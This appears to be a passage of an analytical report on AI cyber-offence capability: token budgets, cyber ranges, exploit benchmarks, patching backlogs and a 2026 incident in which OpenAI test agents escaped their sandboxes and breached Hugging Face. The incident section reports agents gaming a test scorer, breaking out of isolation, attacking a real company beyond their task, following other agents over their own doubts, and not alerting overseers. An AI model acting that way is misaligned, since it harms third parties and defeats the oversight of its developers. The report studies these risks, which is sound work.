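Repeated runs of the same task help to tell these possibilities apart. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, a model's runs at a METR task either all succeed or all fail. If the runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. Models therefore seem to reliably succeed at some tasks and reliably fail at others of the same length, as we would expect if each task had its own steep curve. But runs can also agree for other reasons, such as a computer fault that affects a whole batch.

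*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested the chain more directly by lengthening decision-making tasks. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. The rest looked more like a sudden drop, with strong models staying nearly perfect until the task reached a critical length. These tasks weren't attacks, so the exact proportions may differ for attacks, but in both patterns a small gain in skill can greatly raise the chance of completing a long task.

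### More tokens, more chances to recover

In the simple chain, the first mistake ends the attack. In practice, an agent can notice a failure and try again. If each try at a step succeeds with probability q and the agent can make r independent tries, it passes the step with probability 1 − (1 − q)^r.

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds at each step on 70% of its tries. With one try per step, its chance of completing 32 steps is about 1 in 90,000. With no change in skill, that chance rises to 5% with two tries per step, 42% with three, and 77% with four.

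Each try uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A token budget sets how much work the model can do before the testers stop it, so it is one of the model's affordances. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI normally allows 100 million, which cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit.

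AISI and the security company Irregular found the same effect on shorter tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run with the larger budget cost only about $10.

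For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If success declined with task length as in the half-life model, the chance of completing a 20-hour task would rise from 11% to 73%. This calculation is also only an illustration, and The Last Ones may be harder or easier than the short tasks used to estimate those horizons. But it shows that a bigger budget can move the same model across most of the steep part of the curve.

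Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. Another recent model's horizon in the same study rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the same increase in budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A test with a small budget therefore makes progress look slower than it is, and the error grows with each generation.

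A fixed token budget also makes long tasks look harder than they are, because it runs out on the longest tasks first. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the hours a person would need, from millions for a one-hour task to billions for a task of several days or a week. Some of the decline in success on longer tasks may therefore come from agents running out of tokens, and that part would disappear with a larger budget.

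Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. An agent that can't tell it has made a mistake will spend the extra tokens on a plan that has already failed. If a step is beyond the model's ability, each try has almost no chance of success, so even thousands of tries may achieve nothing.

An attacker can also spend tokens on restarting from the beginning. If runs were independent, a model that finishes 3 in 10 runs would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. On a range that nobody is monitoring, each failed run costs the attacker only money.

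### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its network has three separately managed parts with stronger security controls. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with the American company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months.

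The important difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find, so it couldn't be sure in advance that one existed. The models' goal was to obtain an administrator's credential from the research part of the network, and they got no hints.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security gives the median times and costs.

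| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short.

Press reports give different times for GPT-6.2 Astra because some cite its fastest run and others its median. The Jakarta Post's "just over five hours" refers to the fastest of twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about three times as long, which matches the figure of about 15 hours in other reports. The median is the better guide to how long the model usually takes.

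AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, even though it had spent the year revising its expectations upwards after results like those on The Last Ones. The prediction was wrong, which shows how hard it is to forecast when a model will first succeed, even for testers who know both the models and the obstacles well.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is much sharper than any on The Last Ones. Astra's eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 76% or more. If Sol had a 10% chance on each attempt and failed every time by chance, then under the half-life model Astra's horizon would have to be at least eight times as long as Sol's, which is about three doublings.

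One explanation for such a jump is that many small improvements added up. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on single tasks and found that average success rose from 85% to 100% on tasks that involved finding and using security holes, and only from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks. At 94% per task, a model would complete a chain of 37 independent tasks about one time in ten, while a model that never fails at single tasks would always complete it. Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy, but the comparison shows that a model can do almost as well as its successor on short tests and still fail at a long task.

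The other explanation is that Astra could do something that Sol couldn't. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they learned across systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. If the network contained an obstacle that a model could pass only by doing original research, success would depend mostly on that one ability. The all-or-nothing results fit this explanation somewhat better than they fit a slow accumulation of small gains, but three models are too few to rule out either.

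From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the time and cost of an attack both fell by more than 60%. The success rate had already reached 100%, so it could not reflect this improvement. The danger still grew, because more people can afford a cheaper attack and defenders have less time to notice a faster one.

### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI and the NCSC list many ways Zero Energy differs from a real attack. Most make the result look more alarming than it should, but some make it look less alarming than it should.

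| Condition in the test | Effect on how dangerous the models look |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off | Overstates the danger of the public versions |
| No people defended the network | Overstates it |
| A misconfigured router gave the models a head start | Overstates it |
| One built-in Windows security feature was off, and the systems lacked the newest updates | Overstates it for well-kept networks |
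| The goal was narrow | Overstates it, since most serious harm takes further steps |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Could go either way |
| The models had no internet access and simple supporting software | Understates it |

The router is an example of a circumstantial barrier that a human mistake removed. AISI had meant the models to break into machines on the edge of the network before they could reach the systems inside. Because of the mistake, they could reach those systems from the start, although they still had no login credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage, since it faced the same range, so the comparison between the models is still useful. The 100% success rate is less informative, because if the Astra models had got past the edge of the network only half the time, they would have succeeded in about half their runs.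 AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

AISI turned the safeguards off deliberately, to find out what the models could do without them. The public versions have protections against this kind of use, and a company that controls its model can also watch for misuse and ban users. Those protections don't work for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove them. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the NCSC, notes that such models are four to six months behind the best ones, and expects them to have cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. Testing without safeguards therefore overstates the danger today more than it overstates the danger a year from now.

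The narrow goal leaves out the later parts of a real attack. An administrator's credential can give an attacker a lot of control, but the attacker would still have to find something worth stealing or damaging, and perhaps keep control after the company noticed. For an AI system trying to escape, getting the credential would be one step among several, and success at it is very weak evidence about whether such a system could take over the world.

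Real company networks are larger than this small, tidy one, so they take longer to search, and their cloud services may add defences. But they also have forgotten machines, old software and staff who make mistakes, all of which make an attack easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh suggests that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

Real networks also have more than one way in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, including deceptive messages to staff and the misuse of genuine accounts. Extra routes make a chain of barriers much weaker. If an attacker has a 3% chance on each of ten independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 26%. Closing nine of them brings it back to 3%, which is why the NCSC's advice emphasizes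 removing unnecessary connections to the internet.

### What human defenders would change

The lack of human defenders is the most important of these conditions. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but nobody checked or responded to the alerts. An agent could therefore fail any number of times without a person intervening, and much of the value of a large token budget comes from being able to retry.

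Defenders make each failure risky. Suppose the earlier model, which gets each step right 70% of the time, can retry as often as it likes, but each failed try has a chance d of alerting someone who ends the attack. Its chance of passing a step before that happens is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3d). If nobody is watching, it eventually completes every step. If defenders catch 5% of failed tries, its chance of completing 32 steps is about 51%. If they catch 20%, it is about 7%. In this example, a moderate improvement in the defence lowers the chance of a successful attack as much as a large fall in the attacker's skill would.

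A more capable attacker makes fewer mistakes for defenders to notice, but it also has to hide the actions that succeed. The evidence suggests that success at hiding them, called evasion, is not rising steeply. Irregular found that the success rate for evasion was 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra, while their other scores went up. At a 52% rate, if an attack required three independent acts of evasion, even a model that was perfect at everything else would succeed only about 14% of the time. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

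Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. But he says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, or proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today.

That share may rise more smoothly than the results on either range. Companies differ greatly in how well they maintain and monitor their networks, so a given improvement in AI will make some of them vulnerable and leave others safe. Even if each network goes from safe to vulnerable within a single generation of models, they won't all do so in the same generation.

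## Finding unknown security holes in software

The first reason *How dangerous is human-level AI?* gives for a steep risk curve is that finding holes in software isn't very hard for good security engineers. If so, software barriers last only until someone skilled enough looks for a hole.

A zero-day is a security hole that the people who maintain the software don't know about. They have had zero days to write a patch (a correction to the code), so even a computer with every update installed is vulnerable. To use the hole, an attacker needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it to do something useful, such as take control of the machine. Many holes never lead to a useful exploit, because some only let an attacker crash a program and others are useless without further holes.

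A program with no known security holes may have none, or it may have holes that the people who looked weren't skilled enough to find. Suppose one model finds a certain hole in one search out of a million, and its successor finds it in one out of a thousand. In a thousand searches, the older model has a 0.1% chance of finding the hole and the newer one has a 63% chance. The same software that seemed secure against the older model would probably fail against the newer one.

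*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old hole in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use the hole to crash machines that run OpenBSD. The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

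### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with the company's earlier models. In one test, the models tried to write exploits for holes in the Firefox web browser. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

In another test, each model made one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. The testers graded the worst failure each run caused, from a simple crash at level 1 to complete control of the program at level 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 failures at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It reached level 5 in ten runs, while Opus 4.6 never did. Similarly, on The Last Ones, a moderate gain in the average number of steps came with the first complete attacks.

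Mythos Preview found many holes in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but Linux's layers of protection stopped it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. When it started with an ordinary user's account, it built working exploits in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four holes. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that block an attack outright to stay useful, but they expect those that mostly make an attack tedious to become much weaker, since models get through tedious steps quickly.

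Anthropic has an interest in making its model look impressive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds holes better than other models do, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's most striking results, however, concern exploiting holes rather than finding them. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding holes, having reported 112 bugs in Firefox, all of them real.

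The evidence on exploits is stronger because some of it comes from outside Anthropic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known holes in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41, and that no other model did so in any of them under the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Claude models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. By July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, put the average for the most capable models at 20 out of 41 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

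### FrontierCyber and its empty top level

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests models on real products, such as phones, databases and browsers. Each challenge has a fixed goal, for example reading a protected file, but Irregular doesn't plant a security hole or tell the model where to look. Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
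|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In *FrontierCyber*, Irregular estimates the difficulty level of each challenge before any model attempts it. The estimate depends on how closely people have already examined the software, how strong its protections are, how much access the model starts with and how many holes it will probably have to combine. The scale runs from textbook mistakes in small programs to new combinations of holes in well-protected systems. Easy challenges are meant to measure basic ability, Medium ones to separate models from each other, and Hard ones to test the best models. Irregular expects Elite challenges to be harder still.

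The forecasts are poor at ranking the difficulty of the three lower levels. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The scores of zero at the Elite level suggest that those challenges are in fact more difficult.

Scores of zero on the Elite challenges are weak evidence that these targets are beyond the reach of any AI, because they don't measure how close a model is to succeeding. If there were 20 Elite challenges, a model with a 10% chance of solving each one would still solve none of them about 12% of the time. Irregular notes that difficulty also changes over time, because something that once took Elite skill can become routine after the necessary techniques and tools appear.

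For the same reason, results from different dates aren't comparable. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%, on an earlier version of the benchmark and 15% on the later one. Only the comparison between Sol and Astra on the same version measures how much the models differ.

Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack. The average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra, so the improvement went beyond finding single holes.

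### Sudden or steady progress

ExploitBench is the best evidence for a threshold. Every model tested could trigger the holes, but only models since Opus 4.6 could do anything useful with them inside the browser's sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage a mistake can cause. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. Cheng and colleagues call this step a "capability cliff".

Other measures rose more smoothly. On CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known holes, the best systems scored about 20% in June 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. The rise was fast, but models earn credit on CyberGym for showing that a hole exists, which is only the first step in an attack.

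Cheng and colleagues also measured how much money models could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Mythos Preview fits the faster trend. The latest test used only 12 exploits, so one or two large thefts can change the total a lot.

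There was no sharp jump in capability between GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also found Sol's most severe security holes. Sol's successes cost about as much as GPT-5.5's, or slightly more. GPT-6 Astra later found several zero-days that Sol had missed.

One possible explanation for these results is that the underlying skills improve steadily, but a complete exploit needs several of them at once. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 32% and the older GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 never gained full control.

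The test's turn limit may also explain some of the apparent sharp gap between models. ExploitBench normally gives a model 300 turns. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap between two of the company's models narrowed when it allowed 600.

As with company networks, the curve could be very steep for a single product but rise more gently on average across many products. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, a large gain over Sol's 15%, but still failed to solve most of them.

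### Finding holes and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find holes first. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Mythos Preview to check their own software. In the first month or so, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious holes, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 holes in a single version of Firefox.

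How much this helps depends on whether attackers find the same holes as defenders. Suppose a program has 20 holes and a model finds each one with 90% probability. After the defenders run the model and patch what it finds, about two holes will remain. If an attacker runs the same model and the two searches are independent, the attacker has an 85% chance of finding at least one hole that the defenders missed. If the model finds the same holes every time, the attacker finds nothing new.

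Real searches overlap to some extent. Garrity (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that maintainers had patched 18 of the holes before Anthropic reported them. But even complete overlap helps defenders only until a better model becomes available, and then they have to search again.

They also have to fix the holes they find, which takes much longer than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public count of the holes its models find in open-source software. The May figures in the table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

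| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 holes a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported holes with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. About 30,000 more possible holes were still waiting for outside experts to review them.

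The backlog probably looks more dangerous than it is. Outside experts had not checked 3,225 of the reports, and some patches go uncounted. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of holes as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them as serious. In the software project curl, five reported holes turned out to be one real hole, one harmless bug and three false alarms.

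Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report holes more slowly. Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 holes in three weeks. So the bottleneck depends partly on who maintains the code, and more money and staff could ease it.

A patch protects only those who have installed it. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an industry report in which the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 to 43 days. The average time between the announcement of a hole and its first known use by attackers fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (2026). That average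 covers only the holes that attackers use. In October 2026, the first reported attacks on newly announced holes in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, came 19 minutes after the announcement.

A patch can help attackers because it shows where the mistake was. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found a correction that developers had just made to a program's source code. It had a working exploit within five hours of the correction, and the corrected version reached users four days later. Attackers may not even need a patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a hole from a rough idea of what it was about, before any public patch existed.

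So far, attackers have used very few of the holes that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck puts the share at about 1%. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google estimate that attackers have used about 0.2% of all the holes found in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude attacks that nobody has noticed, and even a constant 1% can mean more attacks as the number of holes found grows rapidly. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop, the first such case it knows of. Still, the low percentages show that the danger hasn't risen nearly as fast as the ability to find holes.

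### How long defenders have

One reason may be that the developers of the best models limit who can use them for attacks. That protection ends once someone releases an equally good open-weight model, which anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back.

AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, though Opus 4.6 was four months older. On simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI cautions that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's later jump. Kimi K3 hadn't matched it by July, three months after that jump.

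A lag of 4 to 7 months is long enough to deal with a single hole but far too short to clear the backlog. Anthropic says a serious hole takes two weeks to patch on average, and if organisations then take 43 days to install the patch, the whole process takes about two months. At the pace of May to November, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch everything Anthropic had already reported.

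### Whether a barrier could be perfect

If a program has no security holes, an AI system gains nothing from being better at finding them. Formal verification is an attempt to build such programs. Programmers write a precise specification of what a program should do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input, not just the inputs someone has tested.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The proof rules out whole classes of mistakes, including the memory errors that account for most of the holes Carlini and colleagues describe. It took about 20 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs require, but for now they cover a tiny part of the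 software in use.

There is some evidence that verified code withstands a determined search for mistakes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to compilers, which translate code into processor instructions. They found mistakes in every compiler they tested, including CompCert, which has a verified core. But they found none in the core itself after about six years of processor time.

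However, a proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in 2017 and found 16 bugs, which arose because something outside the verified code didn't behave as the proof assumed. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level code were correct. In 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could leak secrets even when the software had no bugs. A specification can also leave out something important, which the proof then doesn't cover.

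Mythos Preview found a security hole in a virtual machine monitor, a type of program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' programs apart and that an AI developer could use to contain a model. The monitor was written in a programming language that prevents memory errors, except where programmers switch off the checks to communicate with the hardware, and the hole was in one of those places. Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit, so the monitor still kept programs apart despite the hole.

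Even a perfect program needs people to set it up and run it. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a head start that no proof about the software would have prevented. An administrator can also give an account too much access, or hand over a password to someone with a convincing story.

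## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and other breakouts

On the cyber ranges and benchmarks, testers told the models what to attack. In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

The three main accounts of the break-in cover different parts of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as the victim saw it. A technical report by OpenAI traces the attack back to the company's own test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the agents for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. AI agents did most of the reading because the transcripts were so long,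 so some details may be wrong.

### The test and its isolation

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security hole, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

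Each agent's sandbox was a virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that stored software packages and could reach the internet. The sandboxes were therefore isolated only as long as the server did nothing for the agents except deliver packages.

The server's security had already failed during training. In May, agents that were missing files for their tasks began leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had used a security hole to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents used a second hole to gain administrator control of the server. Their activity crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then blocked the second hole, rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

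### The attack

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on the server, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the test, so these were a small minority.

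On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that 14 Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents used the credentials to exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's software and ran their first commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

| Barrier | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Missing: every agent could leave messages on the shared server |
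| Wall around the sandbox | Defeated: agents gained full control of the virtual machine that ran it |
| Block on internet access | Defeated: unknown holes in the package server |
| Logins to Hugging Face accounts | Missing in effect: users had exposed their credentials |
| Protection of Hugging Face's servers | Defeated: unknown holes in its software |
| Hugging Face's internal controls | Partly defeated: captured servers held credentials for other systems |

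The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of the attack, which recovered about 17,600 actions.

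The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected those agents to the break-in. This was 12 days after the agents reached the internet and a week after the attack ended.

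OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the run. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

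### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face concluded from the actions it could see that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and they think most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face.

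The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

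OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and most of them continued anyway. A few refused. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

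Modest goals, which Katja Grace points out AI systems may have, offer little protection against break-ins. These agents were only trying to pass a test, and they still attacked a company that had no part in it. The case is weaker evidence about takeover, because that would require an interest in power that lasts beyond a single task.

### Capability or circumstances

Several circumstances made the breakout more likely, and OpenAI could have changed them without making its models less capable. One was that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which probably have no solution. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

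Training had also made the agents more likely to break rules. Faults in the setup of some training tasks made them impossible to complete as intended, and agents that got round the restrictions still earned a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

Another circumstance was the lack of safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the company ran a model on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. This could reduce the model's propensity to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If each attack remained as harmful, the danger would fall by the same factor, though the model would be just as capable.

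The agents still needed considerable skill to get out. OpenAI had closed one hole and rebuilt the server, but agents could find other holes, and they got past the new version within about a day of the tests resuming. In the terms used earlier, the server was a circumstantial barrier, and these models were capable enough to remove it repeatedly.

OpenAI could measure how much capability mattered by running the same number of weaker models in the same sandboxes, on the same tasks, and seeing whether any got out. Neither its report nor the outside investigation describes such a test. The closest comparison is between the two models that took part. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%, but OpenAI withheld the exact numbers of agents in the test. If it launched 19 research agents for every Sol agent, the two models' agents were equally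 likely to join the attack.

The two may not differ much in ability either. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first called the research model "even more capable" than Sol, but OpenAI's August report describes it as comparable in scale. The Sol agents did achieve less. One repeated an attack that a research agent had invented and got into a server, but Hugging Face's controls stopped it from going much further. This could reflect a difference in skill, or just the research model's training in persistence and collaboration.

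Much weaker models would probably have failed to break out on their own. Models older than Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't exploit even the known vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, while the agents at OpenAI had to find unknown ones as well. A weaker model could still have used the message board or the exposed credentials, since neither took much skill.

A weaker model could also benefit from what stronger ones had done, since a barrier that took great skill to break may take very little skill to break again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator control of it.

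### How sharing discoveries changes the odds

The message board let agents combine discoveries when no single agent had made all of them. Suppose a breakout requires two security holes, and each agent has the same small chance of finding each one. A single agent has to find both unless the agents share what they find, in which case different agents can find one each. The table shows the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents gets out, assuming their searches are independent.

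| Chance that an agent finds a given hole | Working separately | Sharing discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | almost 100% |

In the middle row, sharing makes a breakout about 400 times as likely. Without sharing, each agent would have to be about 24 times as good at finding holes to reach the same 49%. The numbers are invented, but they show why it is hard to separate capability from circumstances. With the shared server, the chance of a breakout rises steeply at a lower level of skill, but within each column a tenfold gain in skill still makes a very large difference.

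Real agents gain less from sharing than the table suggests, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Some agents also ignored requests to pause or overwrote each other's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

Even so, the agents cooperated more than one might expect given their different tasks. Some risked failing their own task to collect information about the scorer for the others. The thought experiment about human-level AI left open whether copies of one model would compete when each had its own task. Here they mostly helped each other, though OpenAI had trained them to collaborate and nearly all ran on the same model. The case doesn't show whether systems from rival companies would do the same.

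### Other breakouts in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* names Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. These cases are some evidence that the models could get past the organisations' own defences and would attack real targets without permission. The tests had configuration mistakes, so the cases are weak evidence about whether the models could have broken out of a properly sealed sandbox.

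In other cases, agents did get past a barrier. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR, as cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Meta and Google have also made disclosures.

AISI has published an incident report on its own cyber tests. In 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, agents took actions that the testers had not authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

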